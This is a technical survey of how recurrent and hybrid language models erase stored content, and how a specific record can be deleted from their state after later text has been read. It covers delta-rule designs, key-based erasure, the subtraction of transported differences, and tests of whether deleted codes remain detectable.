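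In Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, one number $\beta$ sets how much to erase and how much to write, and both happen at the same key. Several designs from 2026 separate these choices. The table gives the factor by which each design multiplies the decayed state, with values in rows as before.

| Design | Erase factor | What sets the erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention | $I-\beta kk^\top$ | one strength, at the write key |
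| Gated DeltaNet-2 | $I-(b\odot k)k^\top$ | a strength for each key dimension |
| Query-derived erasure | $I-(b\odot k+\lambda d)k^\top$ | also a direction $d$ computed from the query |
| Erase-then-Delta Attention | $(I-\gamma ee^\top)(I-\beta kk^\top)$ | an address $e$ of its own, with its own strength |
| Stable Gated DeltaNet-2 | $I-uu^\top$, where $u=\sqrt{b}\odot k$ | a strength for each key dimension, applied evenly on both sides |

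The Kronecker Delta Rule and Gated Slot Attention-2 don't fit this pattern because they also use the value to decide what to erase.

In all these designs, the model computes the gates and addresses from the current token with trained weights. No person chooses what to erase, and training rewards only accurate next-token prediction. The designs therefore show that better erasing helps a model manage its own memory, but not that an editor can remove a chosen fact.

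#### Separate strengths

In Gated DeltaNet-2, which has separate erase and write gates, fully clearing the current key requires every entry of the erase gate $b$ to be 1. Otherwise the state still returns whatever it held in the protected dimensions.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained purely recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested their recall with RULER, a set of retrieval tests. They also trained a version of Gated DeltaNet-2 that keeps both gates but adds new values without first subtracting the old ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

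| Model | A number hidden in essays, 4,000 tokens | A long identifier in essays, 2,000 tokens | One of several similar keys, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 62.6 | 38.6 | 21.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.2 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 89.0 | 63.2 | 28.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, no subtraction | 85.4 | 72.1 | 30.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 37.8 |

Subtracting the old value improved all three scores by 7 to 18 points. But the version without this subtraction still beat Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention on two of the tests, so the delta rule isn't the only thing that protects stored items. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues averaged the write gate into a single number, the score on similar keys fell to 35.2. Averaging the erase gate instead lowered it to 30.6, so detailed control over erasing mattered more than detailed control over writing.

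The newer Gated DeltaNet-2 did worse than Gated DeltaNet in one result, scoring 31.8 against 60.6 on the long identifier at 4,000 tokens. The 60.6 may be a misprint, since it is higher than Gated DeltaNet's score on the easier 2,000-token version.

#### An erase step that can enlarge the state

Gated DeltaNet-2 reads the old content along $b\odot k$ but subtracts it along $k$. If these directions differ, erasing can make the state larger. For example, with state (1, −1), key (0.6, 0.8) and erase gate (1, 0), erasing changes the state to (0.64, −1.48), so its length grows from 1.41 to 1.61.

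Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, found that this growth can build up over a long text. When they trained Gated DeltaNet-2 models on sequences of 64,000 tokens, 3 of 8 pretraining runs failed because numbers overflowed. In one run that finished normally, a state entry reached about $3\times10^{36}$.

They then replayed a sequence from a failed run with every write after the first 64 set to zero and the keys and gates unchanged. The states of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention shrank, but the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing. The replay multiplies an early state by the later $A$ matrices, just as later tokens multiply an edit. A small edit to the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 could therefore grow large instead of fading.

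The fix applies the square root of the gate on both sides, so that the layer reads and subtracts along the same direction. Zhang, Hao and colleagues also added an extra write in dimensions where decay is strong. In recurrent models of 1.6 billion parameters, the average RULER score rose from 4.82 to 11.62 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 9.96 for Kimi Delta Attention, but only from 15.85 to 17.35 at 32,000 tokens. These scores are low and come from one training run per design. In hybrid models, a competing fix scored higher at 128,000 tokens (10.52 against 8.78).

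#### An erase address of its own

The delta rule can't actively remove outdated information stored under one key while the model is writing to another. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a layer that computes a separate address $e$ from the current token, removes a fraction $\gamma$ of what the state returns at that address, and then makes the usual update. Erasing first keeps the layer from removing what it has just written.

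In a hybrid with 25 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active at a time, the design averaged 49.4% on six general benchmarks, against 48.3% for Kimi Delta Attention. After further training on longer texts, the gap shrank to 0.14 points. On RULER, the design led at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and was close to the other designs from 32,000 to 128,000. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether old values could still be read back from their original keys. Kimi Delta Attention did better on this test, which is unsurprising because the design's extra erase step removes stored information.

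They also measured how much each erase step changes the layer's current output. The average change was 6.4% with the learned address, 14.3% with a random address and the same erase strength, and 22.3% with the write key as the address. In heads that retain at least 90% of their state per token, the separate address accounted for 69% of the total erase strength, so the model uses it most where outdated content would otherwise persist.

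These measurements suggest that a model can learn to erase without much damage to what it is using, but they don't show what it erases. Erasing at a learned address could have little effect on the output because the address points at outdated facts, or at parts of the state that hold almost nothing. Li, Zhang and colleagues motivate the design with the examples of a corrected fact and a reassigned variable, but they don't track either through the state.

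#### Erasing along the query

Interference appears in what a query retrieves, but the erase step reads only along the key. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a direction computed from the query, with the part along the key removed. They trained models of 340 million parameters with two random seeds and tested them on finding a pass-key in 16,000 tokens of filler. Accuracy rose from 21.8% to 39.8% with one seed and from 21.2% to 59.8% with the other. Using a fixed random direction in place of the query gave 22.0% and 47.0%, so about two thirds of the gain with the second seed didn't depend on the query.

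A follow-up test varied the strength of the added erasure while keeping the weights fixed. Of these studies, this comes closest to erasing on command, although it applies one strength to the whole text. In one of the two models, accuracy at 16,000 tokens was 44.8% with the erasure reversed, 55.0% with it off, 65.6% at the trained strength and 73.0% at double strength. In the other, no setting changed accuracy by more than 2.4 points. Even with the erasure off, the first model scored far above the 21% to 22% of models trained without it, so much of the benefit seems to come from how training shaped the weights rather than from the erasing itself.

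#### Erasing a value as well as a key

The delta rule clears everything stored under a key. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, correct only how strongly a key and a particular value go together:

$$S' = S - \beta\,(v^\top S k - c)\,v k^\top$$

Here $c$ is the target strength, and $c = 0$ erases the pair. If the state returns (5, 2) for a key, erasing the value direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), whereas the delta rule would leave (0, 0). The effect on another stored pair is proportional to the key overlap times the value overlap. With a key overlap of 0.6 and a value overlap of 0.2, the factor is 0.12 instead of the delta rule's 0.6. However, this edit requires knowing the value to be erased as well as its key. Erasing also still differs from undoing the original write, because $v^\top S k$ includes what other entries contribute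 to the same pair.

Hartl and colleagues built the rule into KronLSTM. They report that, at 1.5 billion parameters, KronLSTM is competitive with Gated DeltaNet and related models and often better, especially on long texts.

In *Gated Slot Attention-2*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) add a rule that reverses the roles of key and value, $S' = (I-\beta vv^\top)S + \beta vk^\top$, so that the value corrects the key. Their layer has two tables, one from keys to intermediate slots and one from slots to values. It applies the reversed rule to the first and the erase and write gates of Gated DeltaNet-2 to the second. Used alone, the reversed rule averaged 50.7% on language and common-sense tests, against 53.1% for Gated DeltaNet-2. Li, Ding and colleagues report that the combination beats strong baselines, with the clearest gains on RULER and on LongBench, another test of long texts.

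An outside editor could also use the reversed rule to remove a value from under every key at once, by setting $\beta = 1$, using a value of length 1 and writing nothing new. This might suit a phone number that has to be removed wherever the model stored it, but it would also change every other value that partly points in the same direction.

### What an outside editor would need

To erase a fact with the delta rule, an editor needs its key in every table that stores it. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 recurrent layers with 32 heads each, so each token produces 768 keys of 128 numbers. These keys are easy to get because the model computes them as it reads. Saving them takes about 200 KB per token at half precision.

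An editor who didn't save the keys would have to run the model again over all the text up to the record. The lowest layer's keys depend only on the tokens, but every layer above computes its keys from a residual stream that already reflects the earlier text.

Most facts also span several tokens. A date might take five, and the short convolution carries its content into the next three writes as well, which makes eight keys per table. Erasing them one after another doesn't clear them all. In the small example, erasing (0.6, 0.8) left the state (2.56, −1.92). Erasing (1, 0) next gives (0, −1.92), and the first erased key now returns −1.54 instead of zero. To clear several keys together, the editor has to remove every direction that they span:

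$$S' = S\,\bigl(I - KK^{+}\bigr)$$

where the columns of $K$ are the keys and $K^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse. In the example the two keys span the whole space, so this leaves nothing.

Erasing eight independent keys from a real table clears 8 of its 128 key directions, including anything else stored along them. Erasing a record of 128 or more tokens would empty the table if the keys spanned all 128 directions. Erasing by key therefore works only for short records, while undoing has no such limit.

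Some of those eight keys probably don't belong to the date. Common words such as "on" and "the" likely have similar keys each time they occur, so erasing them for one sentence would also remove part of what other sentences stored under them. An editor could limit the damage by erasing only the tokens that carry the date, but would have to guess which tokens the model uses. The model may also have copied the fact into other entries while reading later text, and erasing these keys doesn't remove the copies.

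No study appears to have erased a chosen fact this way in a pretrained language model. Young deleted single writes in Qwen3.5-0.8B, but selected them with a learned dictionary, not by the fact they held. A fairly simple first experiment would be to put several short facts in a prompt, save the keys while the model reads them, remove one fact's keys from every table, and ask about all the facts. Without access to the state, a user can only type a correction and rely on the model to choose the right key and a high enough $\beta$.

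### A store in which subtraction works

Subtraction is much easier if the memory is designed for it. *Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) adds such a memory, called a notebook, to a small recurrent model that reads text byte by byte. The notebook is one vector of 2,048 numbers. To store a byte, the program combines the byte's vector with a key vector by circular convolution, which produces a third vector of the same length and can be approximately reversed by a second operation. It then adds the result to the notebook.

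The program builds each key only from the last seven bytes of text, using a fixed random vector for each possible byte. A small trained gate takes only the last 16 bytes as input and sets how strongly to write.

In the deletion test, each text contained five facts, apparently 6-byte keys with 6-byte values, scattered among random words. To delete a fact, Fountzoulas recomputed its writes from the original bytes and subtracted them from the memory. The table gives the percentage of value bytes the model then produced correctly, where guessing would score 3.8%. The model had trained on texts of up to 512 bytes.

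| Text length | Before deletion | Deleted fact | The other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 82.5 | 4.3 | 84.1 |
| 2,048 bytes | 81.0 | 3.1 | 84.5 |

Recall of the deleted fact fell to the level of guessing, while recall of the other facts improved slightly, presumably because one fewer entry interfered with them. The same subtraction can show which fact an answer came from. Fountzoulas removed each fact in turn and checked which removal most lowered the score of the chosen byte. For every correct byte, this identified the right fact.

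The design avoids each of the difficulties above. The memory only adds, so what it stores for a fact doesn't depend on its earlier contents, and subtracting the write undoes it. The keys don't depend on any trained layer, so the editor can recompute them from the fact's bytes. The single store feeds directly into the output scores, so no later layer reads the fact and stores it again.

The delta rule would not work here. Fountzoulas points out that for the kind of key this sort of store uses, erasing along one key is the same as shrinking the whole memory slightly. Retrieving with such a key and storing the result again under the same key gives back the entire memory, so a full-strength erasure would wipe out every fact.

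This result comes from a single author, Fountzoulas, who tested models of 0.2 to 3.4 million parameters on artificial facts introduced by a special marker. He has also applied for a patent on the mechanism. He calls the deletion "forgetting with a guarantee" and connects it to the legal right to erasure, which goes further than the evidence. In the test, the model no longer produces the value, but the recurrent part of the model also read the fact, and the subtraction doesn't change that part's state. The recurrent part's recall over such distances is close to guessing, though a more sensitive test might still find a trace of the fact.

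The store also has an optional forgetting step, which shrinks the memory a little with each write. Fountzoulas doesn't say whether it was on during the deletion test. If it was, he would have had to scale down the write he subtracted. At the forgetting rate used at the start of training, and with the average write strength he measured on ordinary text, a write would shrink to about a tenth of its size over 500 bytes, so subtracting it at full size would leave a large negative copy.

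Like this design, Mamba-2 only adds to a decaying table, so within one layer an editor could subtract a record's writes after scaling them by the decay since they were made. But Mamba-2's keys come from trained layers that have already processed the earlier text, and dozens of layers store the same record in different forms.

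## Subtracting a record after the model has read further text

Subtracting a layer's own write immediately restores the earlier state exactly. In the last section's example, subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5.56, 2.08) restored (4, 0). But people usually ask a model to forget something later, after it has read more text.

Suppose the same layer then stores 7 under the key (1, 0), still with a write gate of 1 and no decay. Its state becomes (7, 2.08). If it had never read the fact stored under (0.6, 0.8), its state would now be (7, 0). Subtracting that fact's original write, (1.56, 2.08), gives (5.44, 0), so the layer returns 5.44 for the key (1, 0) instead of the correct 7. The right amount to subtract is (0, 2.08), because the later write already erased the rest of the original write.

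*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) shows how to calculate the right amount to subtract, and why subtracting it usually isn't enough in a model with many layers.

### What counts as deleted

Ramesh compares an edited state with the never-stored state, the one the same model would hold if it had read the same text without the record. If a conversation consists of some text $p$, the record $x$ and later text $u$, the model holds $\mathrm{run}(S_0,\, p\,x\,u)$, and the standard for deletion is $\mathrm{run}(S_0,\, p\,u)$. The state includes everything a program needs to continue the conversation, such as convolution buffers, attention caches and position counters.

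Subtracting a record doesn't change the text that came after it. In Ramesh's example, a physician tells an assistant that a patient has a provisional diagnosis of pneumonia, and later tests rule it out. If the assistant has meanwhile written a summary that mentions pneumonia, the model still reads that summary in the comparison run where the diagnosis was never stored. Ramesh describes, but doesn't test, a stricter standard that would require regenerating every reply the record influenced.

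The same idea exists for trained weights. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes logging a training run in enough detail to rerun the last part without the deleted examples. Under certain assumptions, such as fully deterministic software, the rerun produces the same weights as training without those examples from the start.

Some applications don't need exact removal. Xu (2026), in *Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference*, wants game characters whose memories a player's own computer can revise with little computation. When a record changes, the program deletes the old version from the attention cache and has the model read the new version at the end of the text, but doesn't correct the recurrent state. Xu says that this isn't exact forgetting, and aims only for the character to keep its facts straight, for instance by not subtracting a herb twice after giving it away once. In a test with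 one synthetic character, the important facts survived eight rounds of updates. That may be good enough for a game, but not when someone has to be sure that a record no longer influences the model.

### Comparing the two runs

Let $S_t^+$ be a layer's state in the run that read the record, and $S_t^-$ its state in the never-stored run. Just after the record, at token $\tau$, the two differ by

$$\Delta_\tau = S_\tau^+ - S_\tau^-$$

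Ramesh calls the saved difference $\Delta_\tau$ a receipt. The never-stored run skips the record, so $S_\tau^-$ is the state just before it. A program can therefore compute $\Delta_\tau$ from two snapshots, taken just before and just after the record.

Both runs then read the same later tokens:

$$S_t^+ = S_{t-1}^+A_t^+ + b_t^+, \qquad S_t^- = S_{t-1}^-A_t^- + b_t^-$$

The same token can produce a different $A_t$ and $b_t$ in each run, because the layers below hold different states. Subtracting one equation from the other, then adding and subtracting $S_{t-1}^-A_t^+$, gives

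$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1}A_t^+ + F_t, \qquad F_t = S_{t-1}^-(A_t^+ - A_t^-) + (b_t^+ - b_t^-)$$

The term $\Delta_{t-1}A_t^+$ is the old difference after the current update has acted on it. The forcing $F_t$ is a new difference that arises at this token. In the physician's case, a request to summarise the discussion doesn't mention pneumonia, but the model processes it with a state that the diagnosis has shaped, so the model may write something different.

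Repeating the step for every token up to $T$ gives

$$\Delta_T = \underbrace{\Delta_\tau A_{\tau+1}^+\cdots A_T^+}_{\text{transported saved difference}} + \underbrace{\sum_{s=\tau+1}^{T} F_s\,A_{s+1}^+\cdots A_T^+}_{\text{accumulated forcing}}$$

Subtracting the transported difference from $S_T^+$ gives the never-stored state $S_T^-$ plus the accumulated forcing, so it recovers $S_T^-$ only when the forcing sums to zero.

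Ramesh illustrates this with a state that is a single number. Just after the record, the state is 2 in the run with the record and 1 in the run without it, so the saved difference is 1. At the next token neither state decays, but the run with the record adds 1 and the other adds 0, so the states become 3 and 1. Subtracting the saved difference from 3 gives 2 instead of 1.

Differences in forcing can also cancel. If the next token writes 0 in the run with the record and 1 in the run without it, the states become 3 and 2, and subtracting 1 gives the right answer. The error therefore has to be measured at the end, since the two runs can write different things without leaving an error.

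Ramesh acknowledges that the algebra is standard. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, write out the same ordered product of updates to speed up servers. Ramesh uses it as a test for deletion, but the test doesn't save any work, because calculating the forcing requires a run in which the record was never stored. An operator who has that run already has the state they wanted.

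### What to subtract under each kind of update

Even without forcing, an editor has to update the saved difference before subtracting it. The amount of bookkeeping this requires depends on the layer's $A_t$.

| Kind of update | $A_t$ | What to subtract when forcing is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Only adds | $I$ | the saved difference, unchanged |
| Decays, then adds | $\alpha_t I$ or $D_t$ | the saved difference, with each column multiplied by all the decays since the record |
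| Decays, erases and writes (delta rule) | $D_t(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top)$ | the saved difference multiplied by every later $A_t$, in order |

For Mamba-2, the editor needs only one running product of decays per head. If each key dimension has its own decay, the editor needs one product per dimension.

The delta rule needs more because its erase step mixes key dimensions. Take a saved difference of (1, 0), decays of 1/2 in both dimensions, a write gate of 1/2 and the key $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. One update turns it into

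$$(1,\;0)\begin{pmatrix}3/8&-1/8\\-1/8&3/8\end{pmatrix} = (3/8,\;-1/8)$$

Counting only the decay would give (1/2, 0). Scaling each dimension separately can't produce the −1/8, because the second entry started at zero. The order of the tokens also matters, because these matrices don't commute. An editor can transport the saved difference without building the whole product by applying the layer's own update to it at each step, with the new value set to zero.

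Ramesh tested this classification by building up the update of Kimi Delta Attention one term at a time. At each stage, Ramesh placed the same record before two different continuations of equal length and measured how much the record's effect on the state differed between them. With additive writes alone, the effects were the same apart from rounding. Adding decay made them differ by up to 10.9%, and correcting for the decay removed the difference. With the full delta rule, they differed by 12% to 49%, and by 8% to 49% after correcting for decay.

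Fountzoulas's notebook meets both conditions for exact subtraction when its optional forgetting step is off, because it only adds to what it has stored and an earlier fact doesn't change what it stores later. In the deletion test, reading from the notebook alone recovered the deleted fact 3.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

### Tests on Kimi Linear

Ramesh, of the company Vy Labs, is the preprint's only author. Most of the records are synthetic. The code is public, but no one appears to have replicated the results.

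The main model was Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters, 20 recurrent layers and 7 attention layers. Ramesh used a copy with weights rounded to 8 bits. The corrections changed only the recurrent state tables, not the convolution buffers or attention caches.

In the first test, Ramesh removed forcing artificially. He took the state from before the record and advanced it with the keys, values and gates saved from the run that had read the record, so both runs used the same $A_t$ and $b_t$ at every later token. The transported difference matched the actual gap between the states to within 6.1 parts per million. This confirms that the program carries the difference forward correctly, but it doesn't test deletion, because a model that had never read the record would have computed its own keys and values.

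Ramesh then compared the states with those from a real run in which the record was never stored, using Euclidean distance relative to the size of the state. After about 180 further tokens, the record had shifted the state by a median of 15.0%, and full transport reduced this to 12.6%. The error after transport ranged from 0.7% to 32.9% over 36 comparisons. Between the runs with and without the record, the later tokens' gates differed by a median of 2.5% and their values by a median of 24.6%.

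A longer test followed the error over 4,096 further tokens. It used six invented patient records, each with a distinctive ward code, and placed 0, 4, 16 or 64 other records before the one to be deleted. The resulting 24 configurations all share the same later text, so they are not independent. Immediately after the record, the two states differed by 30.8%. The table gives the median distance from the never-stored state after 4,096 tokens, taken over layers and configurations.

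| Edit | Distance from the never-stored state |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Subtract the saved difference unchanged | 27.5% |
| Subtract it after correcting for decay in each key dimension | 6.0% |
| Subtract it after full transport | 4.4% |

Subtracting the unchanged difference was far worse than leaving the record in place. By then the state had lost most of what the record had added, so the edit inserted a large negative copy of something that was no longer there. Correcting only for decay also made the state slightly worse. Full transport was the only correction that helped, by 0.1 percentage points.

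Full transport removes what is left of the record's original imprint. After 4,096 tokens little of that remained, and nearly all of the gap came from later tokens that the model had processed differently. Ramesh measured the error after transport as a share of the error without any edit. The median share rose gradually from 67% after 16 tokens to 98% after 4,096. Forcing from early tokens fades like everything else in the state, but each new token can add more.

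The lowest recurrent layer was an exception in some configurations, where its input for the later text was identical in both runs. The forcing was then exactly zero, so transport reached the never-stored state in that layer. In the other configurations the inputs differed, presumably because the short convolution mixes a record's last tokens into the next few updates.

In 40 other synthetic contexts, which Ramesh chose before running the model, 128 or 1,024 tokens followed the record. Transport left 70% of the gap on average, less than in the long test. Rounding the weights to 8 bits doesn't explain the remaining gap. In eight of these contexts, transport left 65% to 82% of the gap with the original 16-bit weights and 67% to 78% with an 8-bit copy made from them. The errors with both sets of weights were more than 20,000 times larger than the numerical error Ramesh measured.

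These distances don't measure whether the model can still state the deleted fact. A hybrid model may read the fact from its attention cache.

### Qwen3.5-4B and three other models

Ramesh repeated the test on Qwen3.5-4B with 32 new synthetic records, testing each with a short continuation of about 90 tokens and a long one of about 530. With the later inputs frozen, full transport was accurate to about one part in a million. Correcting the saved difference only for decay left an error of about 10% of the state's size, and using it uncorrected left about 30%. In real runs, full transport left 52% of the gap after the short continuation and 58% after the long one.

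These figures are averages over three layers, from the bottom, middle and top of the network. The error exceeded the numerical noise in all 192 measurements, including those in the lowest layer. That layer's only input is the tokens, which are the same in both runs, so its forcing probably comes from the convolution. If so, an editor could remove it by rerunning that layer on the first few tokens after the record.

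Ramesh also wrote down predictions for Mamba-2, Falcon-H1 and RWKV-7, all with 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, before running them. The predictions were that, with the later inputs frozen, Mamba-2 and Falcon-H1 would need only a correction for decay and RWKV-7 would need the full product, and that all three would show forcing in real runs. The results matched every prediction. The first three columns of numbers give the largest error with frozen inputs, as a multiple of the never-stored state's size. The last column gives the median error in real runs, as a share of the error with no edit.

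| Model | Saved difference unchanged | Corrected for decay | Full transport | Real runs, full transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 2.1 | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ | 102% |
| Falcon-H1 | 3.0 | $2.6\times10^{-6}$ | $2.6\times10^{-6}$ | 104% |
| RWKV-7 | 0.518 | 0.191 | $1.9\times10^{-6}$ | 100% |

The tiny errors for Mamba-2 and Falcon-H1 are weaker evidence than they look. Ramesh calculated each write in these models by subtracting the decayed old state from the new one. Any mistake in the decay would have gone into the write, which is the same in both frozen runs and cancels out, so the test would have passed even with the wrong decay. For RWKV-7, Ramesh calculated the decay and the write separately from the layer's inputs and reproduced the model's actual states exactly.

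The last column, which is more informative, shows that full transport left an error about as large as making no edit in all three models. Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 have no attention layers, so forcing doesn't depend on the model rereading the record from an attention cache.

### What transport costs

Transport on request requires the keys and gates of every token since the record. Ramesh's program logs these for all 20 recurrent layers of Kimi Linear, which takes 481 KiB per token. A complete checkpoint of the recurrent states and convolution buffers takes 41.4 MiB regardless of the text's length, so the log is larger than the checkpoint after about 88 tokens.

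The log would be smaller in a Gated DeltaNet model, which has one decay gate per head instead of one per key dimension. In Qwen3.5-4B the log would take about 200 KB per token, so it would still outgrow a checkpoint of the model after roughly 250 tokens. Liu, Jin and colleagues report a checkpoint size of about 49 MiB, and *Tandem* (2026), a study of running such models on phones, reports 50.25 MiB.

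Transport was also slower than reading the text again. On Ramesh's computer, transport through all 20 layers took 9.4 milliseconds per token, while the whole model read text at 1.32 milliseconds per token. For 4,096 tokens, that is about 39 seconds compared with 5.4. More efficient code could probably narrow the gap, because a transport step involves no more arithmetic than a layer's ordinary update.

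A program could avoid the log by updating each saved difference as the model reads, though Ramesh didn't test this. Each saved difference is as large as the recurrent state, so keeping one for every record that someone might want to delete would take about as much space as keeping a checkpoint before every record. The program would also have to update every saved difference at every token.

To compute a saved difference, the program must briefly hold the state from just before the record. If it keeps that state instead of the difference, it can later load it and have the model reread only the text that followed the record. In Ramesh's tests, this produced exactly the state the model would have had if it had never stored the record.

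Ramesh also tried a compromise between the two methods. The program loads the checkpoint from before the record, rereads only the first part of the later text, and transports the difference remaining at that point through the rest. This removes the forcing from the reread part but not from the rest.

| Share of the later text read again | Error left, as a share of the error with no edit |
|---|---|
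| One eighth | 77% |
| One quarter | 69% |
| One half | 56% |

The error falls roughly in proportion to the amount of text the program rereads. Forcing seems to arise throughout the later text, since a short rereading would have removed most of it if it arose mainly in the first few sentences after a record. An operator who does half the work of a full rereading is therefore left with more than half of the error.

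### Other ways to remove a record

Ramesh's criterion applies only to subtracting a transported difference. It doesn't imply that other deletion methods must fail, or set a minimum on the resources they need.

A simple alternative is to let the state forget. Liu, Jin and colleagues rebuild a recurrent state by starting from zero and processing only the most recent vectors that had entered each group of recurrent layers. They did this to avoid storing checkpoints, not to delete records. With 128 saved vectors per group, Qwen3.5-4B kept 100% of its usual score on one set of long-text tests and 99.7% on another. OLMo-Hybrid-7B needed 512 vectors to keep 95.9% and 91.4%. The attention caches were intact, so the scores don't show how much the recurrent state alone had preserved.

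If the record comes before the stretch of text that the program uses, the rebuilt state contains none of the record's own writes, and the editor needs no saved difference. But the model had read the record when the vectors were saved, so the vectors carry its influence on the later text. The method approximates the state the model already had and leaves much of the forcing in place. It also relies on decay, so it wouldn't work in a design that keeps everything.

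*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports a method for deleting a record from an AI agent, which keeps records, plans and summaries as well as a conversation. The method tracks which later items depend on the deleted record and recomputes only those. Its result matched that of a full reset, but it recomputed 133 tokens instead of 1,235. The reduction was only 1.5 times when compared with a reset that could reuse the cached text from before the record. Such tracking would probably do little to reduce recomputation within a single recurrent state, because almost every later token passes through layers that the record has changed.

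Another approach is to design the model so that a gate can stop a token from influencing other positions. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) does this in a state-space model for images by multiplying each token's contribution by a gate before it enters the recurrence. If the gate is zero, the token contributes nothing to any other position's write or decay, so there is no difference to transport and no forcing. The proof assumes that the gate is already closed when the model processes the sequence, so an operator who decides afterwards to delete a token has to run the model over the sequence again.

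## What remains after an edit, and rebuilding from a checkpoint

A user who asks a model to forget something can see whether it still gives the deleted answer, but not how far its state is from what it would have been if the record had never been stored. A model can stop giving the answer while its state still carries traces of the record, so "the model has forgotten it" can mean at least three things.

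| Standard | How to test it | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer gives the answer | Ask for it | Ordinary use of the model |
| Nobody can detect that the model read the record | Guess the value and check whether the model finds it unusually probable | A guess, and the model's probabilities |
| The memory equals the never-stored state | Read the text again without the record and compare all the stored numbers | The text, and full access to the model |

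### Forty deleted codes

Ramesh tested all three standards on Kimi Linear with the 40 synthetic contexts mentioned earlier. Each context contained three records to keep, then the record to delete, then neutral text. Each record described an item, such as a shipment or laboratory sample, and included an identifier and a distinctive code. The model had to forget the code in the record to delete.

The table compares several ways of deleting the record. The instruction to forget names the record without repeating its code. Masking stops the attention layers from reading the record's entries in their cache. Transport subtracts the carried-forward difference from the recurrent state tables. Replay starts from an earlier checkpoint and reruns the model on the remaining text. The code's advantage is the gain in log probability per token over a model that never read the record, so an advantage of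 0.69 nats would double the probability per token.

| Method | Codes given exactly, of 40 | Code's advantage (nats per token) | AUC | Contexts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3.24 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Instruction to forget | 33 | 3.12 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Transport only | 40 | 3.19 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Masking only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.740 | 30% |
| Masking and transport | 0 | 0.02 | 0.519 | 7.5% |
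| Replay | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 7.5% |

Telling the model to forget the code hardly worked. It still gave the code in 33 of the 40 contexts, and the code was almost as probable as before. After a neutral instruction of the same length, it gave the code in all 40, so the request to forget had a small effect of its own.

In every condition, the model also answered all 120 questions about the records it was meant to keep. This is a weak test of damage to the rest of the memory, because those records all came before the deleted one and the methods all scored the same.

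### Detecting a record the model no longer repeats

The last two columns come from a test in which the tester already suspects a particular code. The tester gives the model three fixed prompts about the record (a direct question, a lookup request and an unfinished statement) and measures the probability of the suspected code after each. The score is the average log probability per token. If the score exceeds a threshold, the tester concludes that the model once read the record.

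Ramesh set the threshold on 40 other contexts in which the model had never read the record. With $m$ such scores and a target of $\alpha = 5\%$ false alarms, the threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 41 \times 0.95 \rceil = 39$$

from the bottom. In the 40 test contexts, this threshold wrongly flagged 3 never-stored states, or 7.5%. A method that leaves nothing to detect should therefore also be flagged about 7.5% of the time, as replay was.

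AUC (area under the curve) measures the separation without a threshold. Pairing each of the 40 scores after an edit with each of the 40 never-stored scores gives 1,600 pairs, and AUC is the share in which the edited state scored higher, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two groups, and 1 means every score after an edit is higher than every never-stored score.

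Masking stopped the model from giving any of the codes but left a trace that could be detected with an AUC of 0.740 (95% interval 0.695 to 0.809). Ramesh calculated the interval by resampling the 40 contexts 2,000 times, keeping each context's scores together. The threshold caught 12 of the 40 masked records, but the interval for that rate runs from 5% to 50%, partly because the threshold depends on one of the highest calibration scores. The trace is real, but 40 contexts are too few to estimate how often a tester would find it.

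Adding transport to masking lowered the AUC to 0.519 (0.511 to 0.543). Some of the remaining excess over 0.5 comes from 40 of the 1,600 pairs, which compare a context with itself. Even a tiny rise in every score would make all 40 count as wins, raising the AUC by up to 0.0125. Without those pairs, the AUC was 0.512 (0.503 to 0.524).

In these contexts, transport had left about 70% of the gap between the recurrent states. Most of that gap therefore carried almost no information about the code that this test could detect, though it still affected other predictions. In the longer test with 4,096 further tokens, adding transport to masking removed the code's small remaining advantage, but the KL divergence from the never-stored model's next-token predictions rose slightly, from 0.035 to 0.044.

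The tester in this experiment needs the right code and access to probabilities, which many services don't provide. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could recover an unknown code. But if the information has only a few possible values, such as a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer, a tester could try them all.

### What an edit to the recurrent state misses

In the table, transport alone left all 40 codes available, because Kimi Linear's attention layers could still look them up. In an extreme version of the same test, Ramesh set every recurrent state table to zero after the model had read an invented patient's ward code, and the first token of the code still ranked first, with a probability of 0.881. This is a single example, but Falcon-H1 showed a similar pattern over 12 configurations, where full transport lowered the median advantage of the deleted value only from 0.80 to 0.77 nats.

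Other work on hybrids explains why. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested RecurrentGemma and Jamba and found that switching off the attention layers reduced retrieval accuracy to zero, while keeping 15% of the attention heads left it nearly perfect. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a model with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads, where only 5 of the recurrent heads mattered much for retrieval. This affects many current models, since Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, list Nemotron-3, Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash as hybrids in production use.

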